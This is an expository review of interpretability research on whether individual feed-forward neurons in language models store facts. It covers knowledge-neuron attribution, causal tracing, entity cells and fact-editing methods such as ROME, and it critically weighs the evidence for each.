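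These experiments concern the meanings of words more than facts about the world, and a neuron for masculine or feminine words has far more uses than one for the capital of Ireland would. But they still show why a test on unrelated facts is not enough to establish that a neuron is specific. Zeroing the neurons for stereotypes might not affect answers about capitals, even though those neurons serve a wide range of sentences about gender.

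### Needed for a fact without storing it

Even a neuron that the model needs for Ireland's capital, and not for most other facts, may not contain the link between Ireland and Dublin. Neurons with several different roles would make "Dublin" less probable when zeroed, but they differ in which other questions they affect:

| What the neuron does | Ireland's currency | Capital of France | James Joyce's birthplace (Dublin) |
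|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies Ireland | Affected | Not affected | Not affected |
| Promotes capital cities | Not affected | Affected | Possibly affected |
| Promotes "Dublin" | Not affected | Not affected | Affected |
| Links Ireland's capital to Dublin | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected |

A convincing test of specificity would therefore include other facts about the same subject, the same relation for other subjects, and other facts with the same answer. Dai and colleagues' overlap figures do not distinguish between these cases.

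A neuron that passes all three checks could still relay an answer that other neurons have retrieved. One way to check is to look for the answer in the residual stream before the neuron acts, as *Darkness Visible* did with "moon". If the answer is already there, the neuron is probably not its source, but if it isn't visible, the result is less clear, given the limits of vocabulary projection.

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) tested localisation methods more directly in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*. They wrote new information into a small set of a model's weights and checked whether the methods picked out those weights. In a second test, they switched off the neurons that each method found and measured how far this erased a text the model had memorised in training. They used GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. According to the summary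 in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the methods can find neurons that contribute to memorisation, but removing these neurons often damages other memorised texts too.

Tests with planted information can show that a method can find an item stored in a few places, but not that ordinary training stores facts that way. In the second test, where training had determined where the text was stored, the neurons often also served other texts.

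### What would justify the word "store"

It would be reasonable to say that a few neurons store a fact if they met all four of the following conditions. The model could not give the answer without them (necessity). Their activations would be enough to restore the answer when the prompt no longer names the subject (sufficiency). Changing them would not affect other facts, including the closely related ones in the table above (specificity). These three conditions would also hold for wordings that were not used to find the neurons (stability).

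There is good evidence that a few hundred neurons, chosen separately for each prompt, are necessary for the model's answer, as in Yu and Ananiadou's test on Llama-7B. The evidence is weak for the four or so neurons that Dai and colleagues zeroed in BERT.

Doubling the neurons' activations does not test whether they are sufficient to produce the answer, since the prompt still names Ireland. *Darkness Visible* ran a closer test by copying the activations of 20 neurons from a prompt about one country's capital to a prompt about another's. None of the five attempts transferred the answer, and the answer's probability changed by less than 0.02 percentage points. Five attempts in one layer are weak evidence, as the paper acknowledges. Elhelo and colleagues had more success at restoring answers, but they used attention heads and sets of possibly thousands of neurons. *Friends and Grandmothers in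 Silico* (2026) reports single neurons in Qwen2.5 that can restore access to facts about a person or other entity. By the distinctions above, though, such a neuron identifies a subject rather than storing one fact.

The original procedure does less to ensure specificity than to ensure the other conditions. Intervening on the neurons that Elhelo and colleagues found left other facts largely intact, but training had selected those neurons for this property.

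Niu and colleagues report how consistently the same neurons score highly across prompts for a fact, which the original study did not. For a typical fact in BERT, two to five neurons score highly on 52% to 96% of the prompts, depending on the relation. In LLaMA-2-7B, the range is 36% to 80%. These results are compatible with the low consistency scores that Chen and colleagues found if each fact has a small, stable core of neurons. But we would also expect neurons to recur if some of them promote a type of word, as the grammar neurons do.

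The sets that Elhelo and colleagues found come closest to meeting all four conditions, but only within one question format and with far more than a handful of components. The evidence suggests that the two to five neurons selected by the original procedure influence word choice and are moderately stable. "Express", the word Dai and colleagues used in their abstract, fits this evidence better than "store".

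## Where the neurons lie, and neurons for entities

Researchers have placed factual recall at the top, in the middle and near the bottom of the network. Dai and colleagues found most of BERT's knowledge neurons in the top layers. The two they list for the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland are in layers 9 and 10 of 12. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) traced recall in GPT-2 XL to the middle feed-forward layers. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) found neurons for particular people and places in the first six of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers.

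Niu and colleagues point out that the BERT and GPT-2 results conflict, and suggest that layers may not explain well where a model keeps different kinds of information. But the BERT and GPT-2 studies examined different tokens and looked for different things.

| Study | Model | Token position | What the search looks for | Where it finds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | BERT-base | Masked answer | Neurons that raise the probability of one fact's answer | Mostly the top of 12 layers |
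| Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | Every token, with a peak at the subject's last token | Groups of layers that bring back a lost answer | Around layer 17 of 48 |
| Yona and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Subject's last token | Neurons that respond to one entity whatever the prompt asks about it | Layers 0 to 5 of 28 |

The token position matters because the same neurons can have different functions at different tokens. In "The capital of Ireland is", they can help retrieve facts about the country at "Ireland" and help predict the next word at "is".

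### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

Causal tracing damages a model's view of the subject, then checks which internal states bring the answer back. GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". To trace this fact, Meng and colleagues ran the model three times:

1. In the clean run, they gave the model the prompt and saved all its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, so that the model could no longer tell what the subject was.
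3. In the restored run, they repeated the corrupted run but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer, and let the model continue from there.

The indirect effect of that vector is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

They averaged this over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. The noise lowered the average probability of the answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the loss (an appendix implies 6.5 points). Restoring the last layers at the prompt's last token also worked, as expected, because the model produces its answer there.

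The effect at the subject's last token doesn't by itself show that the model retrieves facts there, because the noise hides the subject and restoring any vector that still identifies the Space Needle should help. Meng and colleagues therefore restored only feed-forward outputs or only attention outputs. At the subject's last token, feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6.

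They also restored the residual stream while holding the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, but restoring higher layers still worked. Holding the attention outputs fixed did not have this effect. Restoring the lowest layers therefore seems to bring the answer back through the middle feed-forward layers.

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies these properties to the end of the prompt. They supported this by editing the weights of one such layer.

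But causal tracing cannot locate a fact in particular neurons. Restoring the output of a single feed-forward layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten consecutive layers at a time. The peak at layer 17 is therefore the effect of restoring layers 13 to 22, which together contain 64,000 neurons. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used windows of five layers by default in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and also treated each result as an estimate for the whole window.

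There are also exceptions to the average pattern. When the model had to name the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last word of the name. In another case, GPT-2 XL was unsure and seemed to guess "piano" mainly from the word "performing", and no group of feed-forward layers at the subject's tokens was decisive. The overall pattern recurred in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), although attention in the first layers mattered more in those models.

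### Recall in three stages

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that it answered correctly.

To trace how information reaches the last token, they stopped that token from attending to chosen earlier tokens in a few consecutive layers. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45% in earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive the relation before the subject.

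They then projected the vector at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary and measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to almost 50%. For Iron Man, the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Zeroing ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at that position lowered the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers lowered it by less than 30%.

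In the final stage, attention extracts the answer. For 68.2% of the prompts, the answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer at the last token, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. Before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th in the projection of the subject's vector, so attention does more than pass on the subject's strongest association. In 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, an attention head's weights linked the subject to the answer. Some factual information may therefore be in attention weights, where a search for feed-forward neurons cannot find it.

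In the prompt "The capital of Ireland is", feed-forward layers would first add many associations to the vector at "Ireland". The last token would then receive the information that the question is about a capital, and attention would use that information to extract "Dublin".

But the evidence for the enrichment stage is fairly coarse. The Wikipedia test counts any related word, such as "music" for the composer Ferruccio Busoni, even if that word answers few questions about him. Zeroing ten layers also puts the model in an unusual state. Hochman and colleagues found at least one alternative path through the layers for most facts, and they report that the subject's vector at the end of the main path was often not enough by itself. When the earlier layers supplied information about a different subject, Llama 3.1 8B failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen3 8B on 56%.

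Later work also found a larger role for feed-forward layers at the end of the prompt. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied facts whose answer depends on the year, in four models, and found two routes to the answer. One runs through the subject, much as in the three-stage account. In the other, the last token attends directly to the year, and feed-forward layers at that position use it to favor the right answer. For most prompts, the models used both routes, and their contributions added up. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes recall as the sum of several mechanisms. Yu and Ananiadou's value neurons, which act in deep layers at the last token, fit this account better than one in which attention alone supplies the answer.

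### How much the token position explains

If the three-stage account is right, the same model should appear to store facts in early or late layers depending on which token a researcher examines. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tested this directly in four decoders with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered capitals and languages, as well as tasks such as forming plurals.

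Agarwal copied the last token's vector from one prompt into another. The vector carries the relation if copying it from "the language of France" makes the model answer "French" to a question about the capital of France, and it carries information specific to the entity if copying it from "the capital of Japan" makes the model answer "Tokyo" to the same question. In Llama-3-8B, the relation transferred on at least 40% of prompts from layer 10 on, and the entity's answer did so from layer 20 on. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, these layers were 16 and 32.

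Copying the vector at the word "Japan" into the position of "France" produced the opposite pattern. It changed the answer 90% to 100% of the time in early and middle layers, but only 2% to 4% of the time in late ones. The early success is partly trivial, because copying the vector before the first layer is the same as replacing the word. This success shows that the vector encodes which country the question is about, but it does not show that the model has already retrieved the capital.

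Information that would distinguish Tokyo from Paris reaches the last token late, with little of it present there before layer 32 of Qwen2.5-3B. A search at that position for neurons specific to one fact should therefore find them in layers near the top, even if the model did most of the retrieval in much earlier layers at another token. The same reasoning probably applies to BERT's masked position, although Agarwal tested only decoders.

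BERT also differs from GPT-2 in learning to fill in masked words. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, help separate the effect of this difference from that of token position. Masked diffusion models write text by filling in masked tokens over several steps, so they resemble BERT in how they learn. Park and Jo compared two of them, LLaDA and Dream, with decoders of the same size and depth. Dream started from the weights of the decoder it was compared with, Qwen2.5-7B.

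Causal tracing found the same two locations in all four models: early to middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token, and mainly attention in the upper layers at the answer's position. The early peak was weaker and more spread out in the masked models, even when Park and Jo compared facts that both models knew equally well. Multiplying activations by gradients, which is closer to Dai and colleagues' method, pointed to the same early location. So neither masked training nor using gradients is enough to make factual recall appear in the top layers. BERT is much smaller and older than these models, though, and tracing BERT itself would be the most direct check.

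Position alone doesn't explain which layers the neurons are in. Chen and colleagues applied the same attribution method to two multilingual models and found neurons mainly in the final layers of m-BERT, but in the early, middle and final layers of m-GPT. They suggest that decoders refine their predictions more gradually than encoders. Some of the early neurons could also be responding to the relation, which reaches the last token sooner than information about the subject.

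The layers where neurons are found also depend on the search method. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) compared three ways of finding neurons for knowledge that involves images. Its own method selected neurons mostly in the middle and later layers, while another selected mainly early layers and the third mainly the final layer. A layer number is therefore hard to interpret without the token position and the selection rule.

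### Early attention in Qwen models

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* that the type of model matters as well. They traced 100 facts in each of 17 models. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early feed-forward layers at the subject's last token usually had the largest effect. In Qwen2.5 models, and in DeepSeek models built on them, restoring early attention layers also had a strong effect.

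Their other tests give conflicting evidence about what this means. When they restored the residual stream but held the most important attention layer at its corrupted value, the effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B fell by only 8%, compared with 84% when they held a feed-forward layer instead. But when they zeroed attention outputs at the subject's last token in five consecutive early layers, Qwen2.5 predicted far fewer words related to the subject. Choe and colleagues trust the zeroing test more because information can bypass a single blocked attention layer, and they conclude that Qwen models keep many facts in early attention.

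A simpler explanation is that early attention has to combine the tokens of a name such as "Angela Merkel" before the model can identify the person, so zeroing that attention would prevent recall wherever the model stores facts. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) gives a similar explanation for strong early attention effects in GPT-J. Holding attention at its corrupted values hardly changed the result there, so the paper concluded that attention helps to recognise the name and is not an important step in recalling facts about it. Repeating the Qwen tests with single-token subjects would help to decide between the two explanations.

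### Neurons for entities

Once a model has recognised the name of a person or place, a neuron could respond to that person or place whatever the question. Yona and colleagues call such a neuron an entity cell, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one person. They searched for entity cells in seven models, using 200 well-known people, places, films and other entities from PopQA, a question-answering dataset.

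Their prompts keep the entity fixed and change what the prompt asks about, as in "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They record every feed-forward neuron's activation at the last token of the name. Because some neurons are always more active than others, they subtract the neuron's average activation on 399 generic prompts and divide by its standard deviation on those prompts. With z as the result, the stability score is

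S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z),

with both taken over the prompts about the entity. The highest-scoring neuron in the whole model becomes the candidate cell.

The stability score S measures how strongly and steadily a neuron responds to an entity's name. Unlike an attribution score, it doesn't use an answer or a gradient, so a neuron can score highly even if it has no effect on the model's output. Dai and colleagues' method compares different wordings of one fact, so it can find neurons that matter for Ireland's capital but not for its currency. S favours neurons that respond to Ireland in prompts about either fact.

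In Qwen2.5-7B, the top cell was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the entities. The two exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", names that are also ordinary words, with top cells in layers 22 and 27. Yona and colleagues ranked cells from all 28 layers together, so the search did not force the top cells to be in early layers.

To test whether the model uses these cells, they multiplied each cell's activation by factors from 1 down to −3. Multiplying the Barack Obama cell's activation by −3 reduced a normalised score for correct answers about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed an automatic version of this test, which required a substantial drop for the target entity without a general breakdown of the model.

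Multiplying a cell's contribution by −3 is a harsher intervention than zeroing it, because it also subtracts three times the original contribution from the signal. If a cell supplies one of four equal contributions to the signal for Obama, zeroing it leaves three quarters of the signal, but multiplying it by −3 cancels the signal. The test shows that the cell can block access to facts about Obama, but not that the model depends on it.

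They also tried the reverse, replacing the name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?". At the "X" token, they set the model's internal vector to an average over many entities, then activated one cell. They counted a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens. On the 109 questions that the model could answer given the real name, activating the entity's own cell restored 63.3% of the answers. Activating a different entity's cell restored 1.8%, as did using the average vector alone. Activating several cells per entity instead of one raised the number of entities that passed from 41 to 42, out of 79.

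An entity cell can also respond to more than one sequence of tokens for the same entity. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. "FBI" and its full form shared a neuron, as did "Paris" written in several scripts.

### Selection and weaker results in other models

Several steps in the procedure favour these results. The entities are popular, and Yona and colleagues note that cells are easier to find for popular entities. The injection test covers only the 131 cells that passed the suppression test. The 63.3% is a share of only the questions the model could already answer, and it represents 69 answers out of the 262 questions about those 131 entities.

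They also chose the activation strength separately for each entity, taking the best of nine values from 1 to 200. They acknowledge that this may make the result look better than a fixed strength would. A fair comparison requires the same choice of strengths for the wrong cells. Even so, the gap between 63.3% and 1.8% is too large to attribute to tuning alone.

The ranking is less reliable than the results it produced, because it used only two prompts per entity. A neuron with z values of 10 and 12 has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 121. One with values of 2.00 and 2.01 scores about 800, although its response is much weaker. Among Qwen2.5-7B's 530,432 neurons, some will have nearly equal values by chance. Such neurons could account for some of the 69 cells that failed the suppression test. Using more prompts would reduce the problem.

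Some cells may also respond to a word instead of an entity. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same top cell, which passed the suppression test for both. Troy shares a top cell with Helen of Troy, and Japan shares one with the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end in the same word, but New York and New York City have different top cells. The acronym and the different scripts show that not every cell depends on a fixed spelling. Still, a stricter test of specificity would compare entities with overlapping names, as well as unrelated people such as Obama and Trump.

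The results carried over well to the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities. In that model, 123 cells passed the suppression test. Qwen3-8B also had early candidate cells, but suppressing and activating them gave weaker and noisier effects. Outside the Qwen family, few cells passed both tests.

| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test, of 200 | Of those, cells that also passed the injection test |
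|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The injection column counts entities for which activating up to five cells restored enough of the answer's probability, so it is a different measure from the 63.3% of answers. In the four models outside the Qwen family, the candidates were generally deeper and more spread out. When the form of the name changed, the search found exactly the same cell only 30% to 50% of the time. OLMo had the best injection results of the four, but suppressing a cell in OLMo also harmed answers about the control entity. Llama and Mistral may represent entities with groups of neurons that a search for one top neuron misses.

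### From entities to facts

Entity cells are good evidence that a single neuron can strongly affect what a modern model recalls, at least in Qwen2.5-7B. But they don't show that any neuron holds a single fact, since an entity cell by definition responds to its entity across many relations.

An entity cell in a feed-forward layer has a fixed output vector, so activating it adds the same vector whether the question is about Ireland's capital or its currency. Other parts of the model must determine whether the answer is "Dublin" or "euro". The vector might contain many facts about Ireland, from which later layers select one, or it might only identify Ireland and let later layers retrieve the facts. Yona and colleagues prefer the second reading and describe the cells as access points to knowledge distributed elsewhere. Geva and colleagues' finding that feed-forward layers keep adding associations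 to the subject supports this, though it comes from different models. Activating an entity cell while zeroing the later feed-forward layers at the same token would be a more direct test.

However, models may not always identify an entity in a separate step. Hochman and colleagues tried to decode the full name of a multi-token entity from the layers on its main path, and succeeded in only 12.9% of cases in Llama 3.1 8B and 9.1% in Qwen3 8B. This is only indirect evidence against a general role for entity cells, because a vector could identify an entity without allowing the model to spell out its name.

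A model can also develop neurons for entities more easily than neurons for facts, because one neuron for Ireland can help with every question about the country, while a neuron for its capital would help with only one. The reasoning of Dravid and colleagues therefore implies that famous entities should get their own neurons long before individual facts about them do.

Qwen2.5-7B has a neuron for Dublin, neuron 3121 in layer 4, which passed the suppression test. It responds when Dublin is the subject of a prompt. In "The capital of Ireland is", Dublin is the missing answer, and the neuron may play no part in producing it. Suppressing the neuron on that prompt would show whether the model uses it both to recognise Dublin and to recall it.

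## Changing facts by editing knowledge neurons

Finally, Dai and colleagues claim that editing a fact's neurons in BERT changes the fact stored in the model. An edit changes a neuron's output vector, which is part of the model's parameters, so unlike zeroing or doubling an activation, it stays in effect for every later prompt. If a few neurons store the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, rewriting their output vectors should make the model name another city without changing its answer about France.

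### The original edits in BERT

To update a fact, Dai and colleagues found its knowledge neurons and kept only those shared by fewer than 10% of the facts with the same relation. They then changed the output vector vᵢ of each remaining neuron to

vᵢ − λ₁t + λ₂t′, with λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 8,

where t is the embedding of the old answer and t′ that of the new one. BERT also uses these embeddings to score words at its output, so an edited neuron should push it towards the new answer whenever the neuron is active.

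For each relation, *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* sampled ten facts that BERT had learned and tried to change each answer to a random one of the same type, such as one city to another. Each edit changed about four neurons. For comparison, the paper made the same edits to randomly chosen neurons.

| | Knowledge neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| BERT no longer gives the old answer | 48.5% | 4.7% |
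| BERT gives the new answer | 34.4% | 0.0% |
| Rise in perplexity, same relation | 8.4 | 10.1 |
| Rise in perplexity, other relations | 7.2 | 4.3 |

Changing four neurons therefore made BERT give the chosen answer about a third of the time. In about 14% of cases BERT gave some other answer, and in just over half it kept the old one. Editing knowledge neurons harmed other relations more than editing random neurons did, though the side effects look modest given that BERT's perplexity on most relations was already above 100.

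Random neurons are a weak control because many of them are nearly inactive on any given prompt, so changing their output vectors has little effect. A better control would be neurons that are as active on the prompt as the knowledge neurons but have low attribution scores. The edit adds eight times as much of the new answer as it removes of the old one, so it might also work on an active neuron that never promoted the old answer.

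In a second experiment, Dai and colleagues tried to erase whole relations that often involve personal information. For each relation, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the knowledge neurons for its facts and set their output vectors to zero.

| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change | Change on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | +107% | +1% |
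| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | +37% | +4% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | +128% | +4% |
| Work location | 58 | 140 | +141% | +10% |

The edit mainly damaged the intended relation, which is good evidence that the 20 neurons matter more for it than for the others. But "erasing" is too strong a word. Perplexity is the inverse of a typical probability, so the correct citizenship kept almost three quarters of its original probability, falling from about 3.6% to 2.6%. For birthplaces, the typical probability was already below 0.1% before the edit, so there was little to erase. The experiment also had no control with random neurons.

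### How researchers score an edit

Perplexity gives only a rough idea of whether an edit did what it should. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, defined three measures that later work has largely kept:

- Reliability is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt.
- Generality is the share of rewordings on which it gives the new answer.
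- Locality is the share of unrelated prompts on which its answer stays the same.

An edit needs reliability, generality and locality. A method that does nothing has perfect locality. If the new answer is "Paris", a method that makes the model answer "Paris" to every question has perfect reliability and generality. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) still uses these three measures for Qwen3 models, though it measures locality by whether the original prediction remains among the top five.

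The two datasets Yao and colleagues used differ in what counts as unrelated. ZsRE consists of questions with machine-made rewordings, and its locality test uses questions from a separate collection. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built, has 21,919 false statements to which a model initially assigns a lower probability than the truth. Its locality test uses prompts about similar subjects with the same relation and original answer. For example, after an edit that moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, the model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. This test is much harder because these prompts are the most likely to activate the same neurons.

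### Knowledge-neuron editing in T5-XL and GPT-J

Yao and colleagues tried Dai and colleagues' method on T5-XL, an encoder-decoder model with 3 billion parameters, and on GPT-J, a decoder-only model. They edited one fact at a time and undid each edit before making the next. The table includes rank-one model editing (ROME), explained below, which they could use only on GPT-J.

| Model and dataset | Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
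|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XL, ZsRE | Knowledge neurons | 22.51% | 22.70% | 16.43% |
| T5-XL, CounterFact | Knowledge neurons | 47.86% | 46.78% | 57.10% |
| GPT-J, ZsRE | Knowledge neurons | 11.34% | 9.40% | 90.03% |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | Knowledge neurons | 1.66% | 1.38% | 58.28% |
| GPT-J, ZsRE | ROME | 99.18% | 94.90% | 99.19% |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | ROME | 99.80% | 86.63% | 93.61% |

Niu and colleagues cite the reliability figures as evidence against the knowledge neuron thesis. The edits did especially poorly for GPT-J on CounterFact, where they produced the intended answer less than 2% of the time but changed about 42% of the answers that should have stayed the same. The neurons clearly affected the output, so the failure was not simply due to weak edits.

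Edits did not consistently work less well in larger models than in BERT. BERT gave the new answer 34.4% of the time, which is between T5-XL's two scores, and only GPT-J did much worse. The generality scores are also almost equal to the reliability scores, as expected if the neurons work across wordings. But T5-XL's locality on ZsRE was only 16%, and an edit that disrupts most of the model's answers could, for that reason alone, affect different wordings equally.

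The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the method. Yao and colleagues ran a reimplementation with the default settings. The constants 1 and 8 suited BERT, but other models have embeddings and activations of different sizes, so the same constants could produce a much weaker or stronger edit. Dai and colleagues had tested the method only on single-word answers and facts that BERT already knew. The low scores are therefore evidence against the full editing procedure, but it is hard to tell how much of the failure is due to the choice of neurons.

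### Rank-one editing

ROME edits one feed-forward layer in the middle of the network instead of a few selected neurons. Meng and colleagues treat the layer's second matrix, W, as a memory that maps each vector of activations to an output. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they proceed in three steps:

1. They run the model on short random texts that end with "Space Needle" and average the layer's activations at the last token of the name. Call the resulting vector a.
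2. They search for an output vector b that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the subject remains the same kind of thing.
3. They change W so that it maps a to b, while disturbing its other outputs as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

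W′ = W + d(C⁻¹a)ᵀ, where d = (b − Wa) / (aᵀC⁻¹a).

The matrix C records how activations vary together across Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by a gives Wa + (b − Wa) = b, as required. For another subject with activations a₂, the output changes by d times aᵀC⁻¹a₂, which is small if the two subjects produce different enough activations.

ROME adds a rank-one matrix, meaning the product of one column and one row. Within a single layer, the edit of Dai and colleagues has the same form. It adds the vector 8t′ − t to the output vectors of the chosen neurons, so its row contains a 1 for each of them and a 0 for all others. ROME calculates both the column and the row from the model, and its row can give a different weight to each of the layer's 6,400 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The two methods also differ in which layers they edit.

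Meng and colleagues compared editing methods on 7,500 CounterFact statements in GPT-2 XL. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one, which is easier than making it the top prediction.

| | New answer preferred, edited prompt | New answer preferred, rewordings | Old answer preferred, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
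| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Even with this lenient measure, editing knowledge neurons improved on the unedited model by only 6.5 points. ROME nearly always worked and had little effect on similar subjects. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had collaborated with "a fellow physician". It still wrongly described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

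This is strong evidence that ROME is the better editor, but it doesn't show that facts are too spread out for a few neurons to control. To test that, one could use ROME to compute the edit but restrict it to four neurons, or apply the fixed vector 8t′ − t to a whole layer. Either experiment would separate the effect of the number of neurons from the effect of the edit's content.

A ROME edit can also change answers to other questions about the subject, because the vector a represents the subject and the edit can take effect whenever the subject's name appears. Yao and colleagues found that in GPT-J, only 79% of answers about the subject's other properties stayed the same. When they referred to the subject by another name, such as "ping pong" for "table tennis", the model gave the new answer only 37% of the time.

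### Reversed statements and synonyms

If an edit changes what a model knows, the new fact should also show up in statements that follow from it. Niu and colleagues tested this with ROME in two ways. In the symmetry test, they edited "Ottawa is the capital of" to make the answer Italy, then checked whether the model preferred "Ottawa" to "Rome" after "The capital of Italy is". They also tested the opposite direction by making Rome the capital of Canada and checking whether the model preferred "Canada" to "Italy" after "Rome is the capital of". In the synonym test, they changed Anaxagoras's field from philosophy to linguistics and checked whether the model preferred "linguist" to "philosopher".

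| Edited relation | Test | GPT-2 XL: reliability | GPT-2 XL: test score | LLaMA-2 7B: reliability | LLaMA-2 7B: test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field of work | Synonym | 99.82% | 52.35% | 100% | 58.36% |
| Capital of | Symmetry | 96.37% | 23.71% | 100% | 33.40% |
| Capital | Symmetry | 99.79% | 25.17% | 100% | 33.64% |

The edits almost always worked on the edited prompt, but carried over to the reversed statement only a quarter to a third of the time. Edits can also fail to carry over to synonyms. After GPT-2 XL was edited to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and "odontalgia". Niu and colleagues see these failures as further support for their token-pattern view.

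One of the symmetry tests is not quite fair. Rome could become the capital of Canada and still be the capital of Italy, so "Italy" remains a reasonable answer to "Rome is the capital of". The test in the other direction, where the model has to name a country's capital, mostly avoids this problem because a country usually has one capital. Its scores are just as low, so the ambiguity can't be the main explanation for the low scores. Scores for the unedited models would also help, since a model may sometimes rank the new answer higher even before the edit.

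These failures may not be evidence against storage in feed-forward layers. Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that their edits work in only one direction, and they think GPT stores a statement and its reverse separately. If so, a correct edit of one should leave the other unchanged. The toothache example has a similar explanation. ROME attaches the new answer to the activations for "toothache", and "odontalgia" produces different activations.

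GPT-J can draw the reverse conclusion when the new fact is in its prompt. When Yao and colleagues put the fact and some worked examples in the prompt, the model answered 93% of reversed questions correctly, compared with 46% after editing with ROME. They also tested conclusions that need a second fact. For example, if an edit moves the engineer Watts Humphrey's studies from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, the correct answer to where he lived as a student changes from Dublin to Ann Arbor. ROME passed 51% of these tests and prompting passed 55%. GPT-J can therefore sometimes reason from a new fact, but changing the weights of one layer often fails to make the fact available for reasoning.

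### Whether tracing finds the best place to edit

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to help choose which layers to edit, and found that edits generalised best around layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, close to the tracing peak. They took this agreement as evidence that the facts are stored there. But both results were averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing also predicts the best layer to edit for a particular fact.

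If causal tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work better in layers with large tracing effects. "Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) tested this by applying ROME at nine different layers of GPT-J, using 652 facts the model knew. Each edit received a rewrite score, which is the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

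Part of the reason is that ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success and with fine-tuning methods. They also tried tasks closer to causal tracing, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or forcing the model to give the right answer when noise hides the subject. Tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance in any of these.

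They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to do so. An edit in one layer can then override information that the model gathers in others. Meng and colleagues similarly conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. A successful edit in a middle layer is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored there before.

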